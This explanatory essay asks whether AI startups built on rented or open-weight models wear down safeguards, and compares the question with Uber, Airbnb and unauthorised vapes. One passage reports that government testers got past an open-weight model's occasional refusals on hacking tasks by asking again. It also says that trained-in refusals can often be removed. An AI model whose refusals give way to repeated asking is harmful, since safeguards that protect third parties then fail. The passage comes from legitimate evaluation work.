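# Do lightly constrained startups built on rented AI models compete away safety restrictions?

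## How new firms can wear down a rule, and what it means to rent a model

Firms in many industries work under restrictions that cost them money, such as licences, inspections, age checks, and limits on what they may sell and to whom. Sometimes a new firm, which economists call an entrant, joins the market without following a restriction. It can often charge less or offer more than the established firms, called incumbents, that still comply. The incumbents and the regulators then have to decide how to respond.

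Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also put safeguards on them. They filter a model's output, check users' ages, forbid some uses in their terms, delay a release, or train the model to refuse certain requests. A startup can sell an AI product without training its own model by renting one from a supplier and building an app around it. If these startups win customers by offering fewer safeguards, more careful companies may not keep theirs. Legal and business scholars have described how similar contests in other industries tend to go.

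### Entrants that count on the law changing

The American law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry named one form of the contest in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). The title refers to entering a business where changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan". Uber and Airbnb are prominent examples. So is Tesla, which wanted to sell cars directly to drivers in states that required carmakers to sell through independent dealers. Ordinary corporate lobbying, by contrast, mostly defends a business that is already legal and profitable. Regulatory entrepreneurship also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm changes the legal form of a deal, but not its substance, to come under a lighter rule.

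An earlier draft of the article, Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), describes the tactics. The firms start selling before they have permission, in what they describe as a legal grey area. If the technology is new, they can argue that lawmakers who had never seen their kind of business cannot have meant to forbid it. Then they grow as fast as they can, at a loss if necessary, so that they are "too big to ban" by the time regulators act. They also get their customers to lobby for them. The fantasy-sports sites FanDuel and DraftKings had each spent more than $100 million on television advertising before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in November 2015. By then, FanDuel had collected over 145,000 petition signatures in two weeks. According to Barry and Pollman's 2017 summary on the Oxford Law Blogs, both companies later paid millions to settle investigations,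 and their users helped them secure laws that let them operate.

These tactics work better against some laws than others. If the only penalty is a modest fine on the company, a firm can treat it as a cost of doing business. The threat of prison is harder to dismiss. In some US states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and Barry and Pollman think this has made mobile-payment startups more careful. State and local rules are also easier targets than national ones because they change faster, the political fights cost less, and a company can pick the places where it expects to win. Tesla made more headway this way against the dealership laws than the big carmakers had in fifty years. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, went bankrupt after fighting national copyright law in federal court, where petitions count for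 little.

A credible promise from the regulator not to enforce the rule would serve the firm as well as a formal repeal.

In *Spontaneous Deregulation* (2016), Benjamin Edelman and Damien Geradin look at much the same companies from the incumbents' side. They describe "spontaneous private deregulation", in which platforms ignore the rules and regulation covers less and less of what people buy, though no legislator has repealed anything. One of their precedents is the car. From 1865, Britain's Locomotive Acts limited mechanical vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and required a person with a red flag to go at least 60 yards ahead. A few drivers ignored the law and risked the fine. Over time people saw that cars were useful and the fears proved overblown, and Parliament loosened the rules considerably in 1896.

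### Whether the rule was worth keeping

Defenders of the platforms think many of the rules that startups skip are as dispensable as the red flag rule. *A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, is a direct reply to Edelman and Geradin. It proposes the term "regulatory bricolage", meaning that the entrant repairs a broken set of rules. A New York taxi medallion, the permit to run a cab, cost over $1 million before Uber and Lyft arrived. Such permits keep competitors out. They are also supposed to guarantee a minimum quality of service, but according to the reply, empirical studies rarely find that they do.

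Barry and Pollman give this view some support. In 1950, fewer than 5% of Americans worked in jobs that required a licence. By the time Barry and Pollman wrote, more than 30% did, and the licensed jobs included hair braiding. Rules like these benefit a small, organised group a lot and harm everyone else a little, so the people harmed seldom fight them. A new firm with many users has a reason to organise those people. A later law review article, *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), goes further and describes some of this lawbreaking as an overlooked chance for democratic feedback. Barry and Pollman are more cautious, because the companies want profit and will push for whatever law suits them, good or bad.

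The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Edelman and Geradin also think that some rules protect customers who hardly need it. A passenger can see that a car is dirty and give the driver a poor rating. They worry more about rules that protect people other than the customer, such as a city's requirement that short-term rentals have special fire-safety equipment. A guest may happily accept a cheaper room without it, but the neighbours whom a fire would reach have no say. In a field experiment, Edelman and two colleagues found another harm that a guest's own rating would not show. Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept requests from guests whose names suggested they were black.

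So the Mercatus argument is fairly strong for entry permits and much weaker for safety rules that benefit bystanders. Some AI safeguards mostly protect the user, such as an age check on a chatbot, where the user may be a child who judges the risk poorly, while others protect strangers, such as a refusal to write malware. If customers leave a company because its model refuses to write malware, their leaving doesn't show whether the refusal was a good idea.

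### How a restriction erodes

A restriction can erode in three ways, and any of them can happen without the others. In *loss of customers*, buyers move to firms that do not apply the restriction, so the incumbents still follow it but serve a shrinking share of the market. In *imitation*, the incumbents drop it to keep up. In *relaxation*, lawmakers or regulators weaken it for everyone.

Imitation is the easiest of these to misread, because a firm can copy a rival's product without dropping a rule. Edelman and Geradin advise incumbents to copy the best parts of an entrant's model, and many have. Taxi fleets, for example, introduced booking apps but kept buying licences. The kind of imitation that matters for safeguards is dropping a restriction, as music sellers did. They had encrypted their files so that buyers could play them only on certain devices, though no law required it. Under pressure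 from piracy and online retailers, they ended up selling unencrypted files.

Incumbents can also come to ask for looser rules. When Federal Express lobbied the US Congress to deregulate air cargo, its largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, at first supported the existing rules but then changed sides. Congress passed deregulation in 1977, about a year after the lobbying began in earnest. Barry and Pollman treat this as a lucky combination of events that a startup could not have planned.

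A fourth possibility is that nothing erodes, because the entrant serves customers who would never have bought from the incumbents. Some travellers want a hotel with a front desk that is open all night, while others like staying in a stranger's spare room. If the two groups hardly overlap, the hotel loses little business and has no reason to change. The entrant's product can still do harm in such a market, but it does not lower anyone else's standards. To distinguish this case from one where incumbents are losing customers, one has to know where the entrant's customers came from, which its sales figures alone do not show.

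Incumbents who complain about entrants usually want both sides to face the same restriction in practice. Regulators can hold entrants to the incumbents' standard, as the courts did when they applied copyright law to Napster, or they can relax the incumbents' standard to match the entrants'. Either would answer the complaint about unfairness, but only the first keeps the protection. It is hard to enforce a rule against many small, quick firms one at a time, so regulators look for a chokepoint, which is a firm that the entrants cannot do without, such as a bank, an app store or a host. For AI startups, the obvious candidate is the company that trained the model, but whether it can serve as one depends on how the startup rents the model.

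### Two ways to rent a model

One way to rent a model is through a paid interface, usually called an API. The model stays on the supplier's computers. The app builder's software sends each user's request there and gets an answer back, and the builder pays by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. Since every request goes through the supplier's computers, the supplier can watch the traffic, filter requests and answers, ban a customer, or withdraw the model.

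The other way is to download the model. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Suppliers of open-weight models publish them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a supplier that does this can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve its safeguards after release or take the model back. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the supplier trained into it, but whoever holds the weights can often remove them easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this without removing its refusals, by asking again a few times.

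App builders have legitimate reasons to prefer open weights. They can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own task, and no supplier can change or retire a model their product depends on.

A startup may be able to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far too much for a single machine with a consumer graphics card, as 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A small firm that wants a model of this size will probably pay somebody with a data centre to run it. That host could restrict how the model is used, even where the supplier no longer can. The supplier also keeps some legal control, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page puts the weights under the company's own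 licence, which gives it grounds to sue but no technical means of turning the model off.

It also matters whether a safeguard is required by law or chosen by a company. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, programs that break into software through a flaw, and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risk of new models is voluntary and does not yet seem to cover open ones.

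The older theories fit legal requirements better than they fit voluntary safeguards. A startup that skips a voluntary safeguard breaks no law, so it doesn't need to grow too big to ban or organize a petition. Its rivals can drop the safeguard whenever they like, whereas a taxi firm that wants to stop buying licences has to break the law or wait for it to change. We would therefore expect voluntary safeguards to be more vulnerable to firms copying rivals that skip them, and legal requirements to be more vulnerable to relaxation and weak enforcement.

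### How good and how cheap rented models are

A startup can rent some of the best models that the leading companies sell through a paid interface, or it can use open-weight models, which are a little behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Each lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November. The measure also leaves out any models the closed companies have built but not released. The research group Epoch AI,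 using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the safeguards matter a good deal. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed leaders of six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found that it lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2 as probably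 the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Index scores may somewhat overstate how well the open models perform in practice, so a lag of a few months on an index can feel longer to a paying customer. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work, though that test came too early to include K3.1 Pro. According to 问舟, K3.1 Pro came first among open models and thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which users gave an AI agent a long task.

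Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's October rates as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest closed models, but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also closed. Older open models can be far cheaper for the same work. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. A startup whose product needs only last year's abilities therefore pays almost nothing for the model. A startup that needs something near the best does not always save money by using open weights, and if it chooses a closed model at the same price, it also has to accept the supplier's rules.

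## Uber and Airbnb against taxis and hotels

Uber and Airbnb both grew by ignoring local rules, but regulators treated them differently. Most American states wrote new, lighter rules for Uber and its rival Lyft. New York City kept its old limits on short-term rentals and in 2023 made Airbnb and other booking sites enforce them, which removed most of the illegal listings.

### The taxi rules that Uber skipped

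Barry and Pollman note that most large American cities limited the number of taxi licences, and that fares often followed a fixed formula. Taxi companies also had to carry minimum insurance, and some cities fingerprinted drivers to check for criminal records. Uber and Lyft claimed that these rules did not cover them, because they only connected passengers with independent drivers. Some of the rules did little except keep competitors out. In Miami-Dade County, according to *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, anyone who wanted a hired car other than a taxi had to book it at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare of more than three times the hourly taxi rate.

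Uber began by following the rules. Its first service used registered limousine drivers in their spare hours. When two other startups, Lyft and Sidecar, let unregistered drivers carry passengers in their own cars, Uber lobbied cities to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". But once regulators had failed to stop Lyft, complying mostly put Uber at a disadvantage. In 2012 it launched UberX, which also let unregistered drivers use their own cars. Uber clearly imitated its rivals, although it was a startup too.

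Taxi companies still had to follow the old rules, and they lost passengers. New York's yellow cabs made about 165 million trips in 2014 and about 103 million in 2018, according to the city's trip records. Ride-hailing trips grew by much more than taxi trips fell, so many ride-hailing passengers must have otherwise taken the subway, driven or stayed home.

### New and lighter rules for ride-hailing

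In September 2013 California's Public Utilities Commission created a separate legal category for ride-hailing firms, the "transportation network company". These firms needed a state permit and had to check drivers' criminal records, train them, have their cars inspected, and carry $1 million of insurance per incident while a driver was serving a passenger. California thus brought back the safety rules in a modified form, but not the rules that limited the number of cars and set fares.

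Colorado's legislature passed the first state law on ride-hailing in 2014, and nearly all the other states followed over the next few years. The companies often preferred to deal with state legislatures because their lobbying sometimes worked better there and a state law could override a hostile city's rules.

Austin, Texas, is the best example. The city wanted ride-hailing drivers to give their fingerprints, as taxi drivers did, while Uber and Lyft wanted to keep their own checks, which searched records by name and other personal details. Voters sided with the city by 56% to 44% in May 2016, and both companies left. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* reports that a few smaller ride-hailing firms accepted the city's rules and replaced them, and that most residents surveyed said they had little trouble getting around. A year later the Texas legislature took over ride-hailing regulation from cities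 and did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft came back.

Some places relaxed the rules for taxis as well. When Miami-Dade's commission chair, a former taxi driver, proposed strict rules for ride-hailing in January 2016, Uber emailed its customers asking them to protest. The chair withdrew the proposal within days. The county then legalised Uber and Lyft and removed much of its regulation of all hired cars, including taxis. Toronto dropped its compulsory training for taxi drivers when it legalised ride-hailing in 2016, so neither taxi nor ride-hailing drivers had to be trained. After a passenger died in an Uber crash in 2018, the council voted to require training for both.

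European regulators were less accommodating. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber provides a transport service and is not simply an online intermediary, because it had created the market its unlicensed drivers worked in and had a decisive influence over how they worked, including the maximum fare. National governments could therefore make Uber follow their transport laws. Two years later the same court ruled that Airbnb was an online intermediary, partly because it did not set its hosts' prices, and that France could not require it to hold an estate agent's licence.

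London already licensed private-hire companies and their drivers, so it didn't need to create a new category for Uber. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes and checked drivers' backgrounds. Uber kept operating while it appealed, changed some of its practices, and won a 15-month licence from a court. The authority refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A court gave Uber another short licence in 2020. Uber never had to stop operating in London, but the threat of losing that market led it to tighten its checks.

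New York City tried to cap Uber's growth in 2015 and gave up. Uber had added a "de Blasio" button to its app, named after the mayor, which showed users a 25-minute wait under his plan. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, Barry and Pollman report. In August 2018 the city council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year and ordered a pay floor, which the city's taxi regulator set at $17.22 an hour after expenses. Uber was far bigger in New York by then, so size alone hadn't protected it. Traffic had become a larger political issue, and many drivers, whom Uber had once counted on as allies, wanted the pay floor.

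### Road deaths and driver checks

Most research on ride-hailing safety looks at traffic deaths. Ride-hailing could reduce them by giving people who have been drinking another way home, or increase them by putting more cars on the road, many of which drive around empty between passengers.

Uber reached different places at different times, so researchers have mostly compared road deaths before and after it arrived with the trend in places it had not yet reached. *Show Me the Way to Go Home* (Greenwood and Wattal, 2017) made this comparison in California and found that alcohol-related road deaths fell by 3.6% to 5.6% after UberX arrived. *Uber and Metropolitan Traffic Fatalities in the United States* (Brazil and Kirk, 2016) found no effect in the country's 100 most populous metropolitan areas. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) found that traffic deaths rose by about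 3% in cities across the country.

Anderson and Davis (2021) suggest in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* that the studies disagree because Uber's start date is a poor measure of how much people in a given neighbourhood used it. Availability explained less than 3% of the differences in use between small areas. Their own results were also inconsistent when they used start dates, but with Uber's monthly trip data they found that ride-hailing had cut all US traffic deaths by 4.0% and alcohol-related ones by 6.1%. Theirs is probably the most informative of these studies, though it depends on data that Uber supplied, and ride-hailing may have grown fastest where drink-driving was falling anyway.

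These studies don't test the rules that Uber skipped, because they compare cities with and without ride-hailing, whereas the dispute in Austin was about whether ride-hailing drivers should be fingerprinted. A service can save lives overall and still be more dangerous than it would have been under the old checks. The evidence on crimes by drivers is thinner. In its first American safety report, Uber counted 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault over about 2.3 billion trips in 2017 and 2018. Some of the accused were passengers, and there was no comparable national count for taxis, so the figure can't show whether fingerprinting would have helped.

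### How New York made the booking sites check

New York State banned most apartment rentals of less than 30 days in 2010, but hosts widely defied the ban. In 2016 the state added fines of up to $7,500 for advertising such rentals. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Happens at Hotels When Laws Restrict Airbnbs?* describes a study by Yiyang Zeng and Mariko Sakakibara, who compared hotels in New York City with hotels in nearby New Jersey, which had no such law until 2020. Hotels where the restrictions applied had a 3.5% larger increase in revenue. Small and cheap hotels raised prices more than luxury ones did, which suggests that Airbnb had been taking some of their customers. Institute for Justice (2016) quotes the head of Pebblebrook Hotel Trust, an owner of 37 hotels, as saying that the company had lost the power to charge what customers might call "gouging rates" because of competition from Airbnb.

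The fines still left the city looking for hosts one at a time. New York City Council's *Local Law 18* (2022) moved the check to the booking sites. It works like this:

1. A host applies to the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement for a registration. The host must live in the home permanently. The office looks for dangerous building or fire-code violations and checks whether the owner has put the building on a list of those that forbid short-term rentals. Rent-regulated and public housing do not qualify.
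2. If the office approves the application, the host gets a registration number and must show it in every advertisement.
3. Before a booking site can collect a fee, it has to send the number to the city's computer system along with the host's full legal name, the address and the web address or identifier of the listing. These must all match a valid registration.
4. The system returns a confirmation number for the transaction. The site later reports these numbers to the city, which gives inspectors a record to compare with the listings.

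A site that takes a fee without this check owes up to $1,500 for each transaction, or up to three times the fee if the site can prove what the fee was. If the city can find the unchecked bookings and charge three times the fee on each, the site loses money by taking them, though a large company could easily pay an occasional $1,500. Hosts who rent without registering owe up to $5,000 or three times what they earned, whichever is less. Hotels and some other buildings that can legally take short-term guests are on a separate list, and their rooms don't need to be registered.

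The new law enforced limits dating from the late 1960s, which allowed rentals of less than 30 days in ordinary homes only if a permanent occupant stayed there too, with at most two guests. Airbnb and several hosts challenged the law in state court and lost. When enforcement began on 5 September 2023, the city focused first on the booking sites, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration Law*. By then hosts had submitted over 3,800 applications, and the city had approved 290, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb and Vrbo hosts under new restrictions*.

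Chicago's experience also suggests that the booking sites' role matters. The city registered and taxed short-term rentals without banning most of them. Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024), in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, compared Chicago with three other cities and found that active Airbnb listings fell by 16.4% in two years. The fall was statistically significant only after the sites began sending the city detailed data.

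### What happened to listings, rents and hotel prices

New York City's law removed most of the short-term rental market. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light* (2025) gives over 38,000 active listings on one site at the start of 2023 and 3,000 registrations in the whole city two years after enforcement began. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a site's total can include rentals of 30 days or more, which the law doesn't cover. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* (2026), an analysis on the blog Datastream, reports that short-term listings on Airbnb fell from almost 13,000 to about 1,600.

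Most of the homes stayed on Airbnb rather than going back to ordinary tenants. By January 2024, according to the Datastream analysis, 44% of the banned listings had left the site and 42% had stayed with a minimum stay of 30 nights. Another 7% had switched to renting out a private room, and 7% were still taking short-term guests, some legally. Some of the homes that left probably went to long-term tenants, but nobody knows how many.

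The effect on rents was too small to detect. The same analysis compared neighbourhoods with many Airbnbs to those with few, before and after the law, while allowing for new construction. Its best estimate is that the typical renter saved $52 a year, with a range from a loss of $71 to a saving of $175. A small effect is unsurprising because short-term rentals had made up only 0.59% of the city's rental homes. Returning all of them to the long-term market would have added about as many homes as New York builds in five months. In Santa Monica, California, a similar rule cut listings of entire homes by 60%, and Chaves Fonseca's *Short-Term Rentals and Residential Rents* also found no evidence that it changed rents.

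Hotels gained more clearly. Late in 2023, average daily rates in New York were 10% higher than a year before, compared with about 3% nationally, although The Real Deal's *NYC hotels flourish post Airbnb ban housing market stalls* (2024) warns against giving the Airbnb law all the credit. *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), a report that Airbnb paid for, says the law raised hotel prices by 14.4%, a figure taken from a draft study by other economists. The effect in the published version seems to be smaller, up to $19 a night, according to Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025). The average price of a New York room rose from $225 to $290 over a year and a half, according to figures from the study cited in the Washington Examiner's *How NYC hotels use regulations to block Airbnb competition*. If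 both numbers are right, the law accounts for less than a third of that $65 increase.

Researchers also disagree about which hosts the law hurt. The Datastream analysis found the densest cluster of short-term rentals in south-east Queens rather than central Manhattan. Many homeowners there rented out a spare floor to travellers using JFK airport. In the poorest fifth of postcodes, a lost listing had been worth almost six months of the neighbourhood's median income, against about two months in the richest fifth. In a 2026 report quoted in the NYC Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *New Research Supports New York City's Short-Term Rental Laws*, the Pratt Center for Community Development, a planning group, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion: that the law "primarily benefits homeowners in low- and moderate-income areas" and restrains investors. Both could be true, because homeowners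 now have a larger share of a much smaller legal market, and many who used to rent out a whole floor can no longer do so.

Some of the business moved across the river to New Jersey, where the city's law doesn't apply. Airbnb activity in Jersey City and Newark has risen by 241% since the law took effect.

### How hosts get around the check

The city's check is good at finding unregistered hosts but much worse at finding hosts who register and then break the rules. The booking site can confirm that a registration number matches an address, but it can't easily tell whether the host is sleeping there. A company that sells access to an AI model has a similar problem, because it can check who its customer is and still not know what the customer does with the model's answers.

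Wahi (2026), in *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally*, reports that the enforcement office's estimate of the share of approved listings breaking the rules rose from 20% to 27% in ten months. In April 2026 the city sued a Brooklyn landlord for allegedly obtaining six valid registrations and using them to rent out entire homes. News 12 Long Island (2026) reports allegations from the same month that defendants used fake names and photographs on Airbnb and put guests in a garage, an office and a mezzanine without the required fire protection.

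Another landlord set up his own website after the booking sites rejected his unregistered apartments, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Files Multi-Million-Dollar Lawsuit to Hold Landlord Accountable*. The city found him and sued over nine apartments in two buildings. A private website will usually reach far fewer travellers than Airbnb, so restricting listings on the booking sites can limit unregistered rentals even though hosts can operate without those sites.

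The remaining violations are also few enough to investigate. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* (2026) counts just over 3,500 registered hosts. If 27% of them are breaking the rules, that is about 950 homes, compared with roughly 18,000 that the office thinks were operating illegally in 2018. But the office is revoking registrations slowly. It revoked its first 17 in the year to June 2026, all because the host had made false statements in the application.

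### The European version

The EU's Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since 20 May 2026, also relies on registration numbers and booking sites, but it leaves national and local authorities to decide whether to limit short-term rentals. Where they require registration, the host fills in an online form and gets a number automatically, and the authority checks the details afterwards. The sites must show the numbers and make reasonable efforts to check a random sample of them. Every month, or every quarter for small sites, they must also send the authorities data on how many nights each home was let and to how many guests. If something is wrong, the authority can suspend the number and order the sites to remove the listing.

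New York therefore checks more strictly before the first booking, and the EU collects more about what happens later. Wahi thinks the European approach is better because New York's check stops once the host has registered. That is a little unfair, since sites in New York must check the registration of every rental they take a fee for and report their transactions to the city. But those reports mostly show that the paperwork matched. The EU's data on nights and guests could reveal that a supposed family home has taken six guests a night all year, though even that wouldn't prove whether the host was there. The EU regulation is too new to show how it affects the number of listings, and the effect will depend on the limits each city sets.

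### Which rules protected the public

Airbnb has tried repeatedly to loosen New York's law. Karp (2025) reports that a council committee held a hearing in November 2025 on two bills to exempt owners of one- and two-family houses. Neither passed, according to *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* by the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, the hotel workers' union, which opposed them. In March 2026 Airbnb asked for a two-month pause during the football World Cup, and the council's committee chairs refused. On 30 November its chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed allowing rentals in hosts' main homes where their leases permit it, with Airbnb collecting hotel taxes, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration rejected the proposal within days, Chu (2026) reports in *Mamdani's admin shuts down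 Airbnb CEO's comeback push*.

Uber won most of its fights of this kind and Airbnb has lost this one, probably in part because Uber's passengers vote in the city where they ride, while Airbnb's guests mostly vote elsewhere. New York's hotels were also much better organised than its taxi owners. They outspent Airbnb on lobbying by 20 to 1 in 2023, according to Boing Boing, and their trade association took credit for the law.

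The hotels' lobbying is a reason to be suspicious of Local Law 18, but it doesn't show that the rules behind it are useless. Neighbours may benefit from more than the fire rules that Edelman and Geradin had in mind. Jin and colleagues found that burglaries in Chicago fell near buildings that prohibited short-term rentals. Much less evidence supports the promise of lower rents. The ban on whole-home rentals did protect hotels from competition.

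Fixed taxi fares and limits on the number of taxis had mainly protected licence owners. New York's 2018 freeze also limited the number of cars, but the council wanted to reduce traffic and raise drivers' pay. Insurance, car inspections and driver checks more plausibly protect the public, and the new state laws kept most of them. States often dropped fingerprinting, though, without good evidence on whether it worked.

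A bill before New York's council tries to separate the two kinds of rule. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 879* (2026), it would let owners living in one- and two-family houses be away during a rental, take four adult guests instead of two, and lock the doors to their private rooms, as long as guests could still reach the required exits. The bill was still in committee in May 2026.

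## Unauthorised vapes against licensed tobacco companies

American law requires a company to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new e-cigarette, or vape. Most of what Americans spend on vapes in ordinary shops goes to products without that permission. Congress has kept the requirement and extended it in 2022, whereas state legislatures rewrote their rules to fit Uber. The large tobacco companies spent years asking the government to stop the unauthorised sellers, then began selling unauthorised products themselves.

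### A rule that the FDA put off enforcing

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, any tobacco product introduced after 15 February 2007 generally needs an FDA order to be sold legally. The maker must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA considers the whole population, weighing smokers who might quit with the product's help against people who might take up nicotine because of it. It has 180 days to decide. Selling the product remains illegal if the FDA takes longer, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit that several health groups brought against the FDA in July.

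The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016, when many were already on sale. Enforcing it at once would have made them all illegal, so the agency gave companies two years to apply and another year on the market during the review. In August 2017 it moved the application deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until their review ended.

Juul, whose small device took flavoured, high-nicotine cartridges, was spreading through American schools around then. By 2019, 27.5% of high school students were using e-cigarettes, and the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, was speaking of an "epidemic-level rise". That year, a federal court threw out the 2017 policy. The court eventually made companies apply by September 2020 and gave them at most a year of protection after that.

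Juul withdrew its sweet flavours. In 2020 the FDA announced that it would act first against cartridges like Juul's in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, and against products aimed at minors. It was less strict about flavoured disposable vapes. The FDA later found that high school students' use of flavoured disposables had risen tenfold, and its reviewers concluded that teenagers had moved to whichever device still came in the flavours they wanted.

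Some makers also switched to synthetic nicotine and argued that the law covered only nicotine from tobacco. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in 2022. Since July of that year, synthetic products have needed FDA authorisation, even if the maker has an application pending.

### How much of the market is unauthorised

Sales of disposable vapes rose from 4.1 million units in February 2020 to 12.5 million in December 2024, according to *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal* by Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking charity. Many come from China, and the brands sold without authorisation include Elf Bar and Lost Mary.

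The common claim that 86% of American vape sales are illegal comes from a Truth Initiative analysis of shop sales recorded by the market research firm NielsenIQ up to March 2024. The 34 products that the FDA had authorised by July 2024 accounted for 13.7% of those sales, and all other products made up the remaining 86.3%.

A newer estimate is lower. In *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) matched the FDA's list of authorised products against sales data from another firm, Circana, and found that unauthorised products made up 69.4% of spending. The data leave out vape shops and online sellers, so the share in the whole market could well be higher.

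Schoute and colleagues counted as legal the products that probably matched an authorised one under a different label, which added 8.1 percentage points to the legal share. The FDA had also authorised some of Juul's products between the two studies, so sales of those products became legal without any change in what people bought. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the FDA removed unauthorised vapes from sale.

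Some of the unauthorised sales come from established companies. In the Circana data, 97.6% of spending on disposables and 50% of spending on refill pods and cartridges went to unauthorised products. Given each type's share of the market, unauthorised disposables made up about 41% of all recorded sales and unauthorised refills about 28%. Established companies sell refills too, and some manufacturers have kept products on the market while they contest the FDA's refusals.

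### The tobacco companies change course

British American Tobacco (BAT) sells Vuse, one of the leading American vape brands, through its subsidiary Reynolds American. In early 2023 Reynolds petitioned the FDA to concentrate on illegal disposables. Vaping360 noted that Reynolds's own best-selling vape, the Vuse Alto, also had no authorisation at the time. But the Alto was waiting for a decision, while many makers of disposables had never applied.

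Tobacco companies were losing customers, and they also lobbied, sued and ran intelligence operations against the unauthorised sellers, according to a Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg, *Battling unregulated vapes, Big Tobacco tries a new strategy*. BAT's American vape sales fell by 33 million units, or about 10%, between 2022 and August 2025. Altria, which sells Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, put its 2028 growth targets under review and blamed unauthorised products. But BAT valued the American market for disposables at about $8 billion in 2024, and a 10% fall in BAT's sales seems too small to account for most of that. Many of the buyers probably switched from Juul's discontinued flavours or from cigarettes, or hadn't been using nicotine at all.

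In 2024 Reynolds launched an unauthorised nicotine pouch, a small sachet that users hold under the lip. It said the FDA never challenged the launch. In April 2025 BAT bought a disposable vape whose previous owner had applied for authorisation in 2022. That August it announced it would test the device in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina as Vuse One.

Vuse One contained synthetic nicotine, like the unauthorised products Reynolds had complained about to the FDA in 2023. Truth Initiative's *Leading Health Groups Urge FDA to Stop Major Tobacco Companies* (2025) lists Raspberry Chill and Watermelon Chill among the planned flavours. Reynolds's spokesman, Luis Pinto, argued that the FDA's reply to the 2023 complaint implied that the agency tolerated products with pending applications. He also said that staying out of the disposables market "weighs on our company's bottom line", but denied that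 Reynolds was simply joining the rivals it couldn't beat. He said the company would sell through large national retailers and follow stricter marketing policies.

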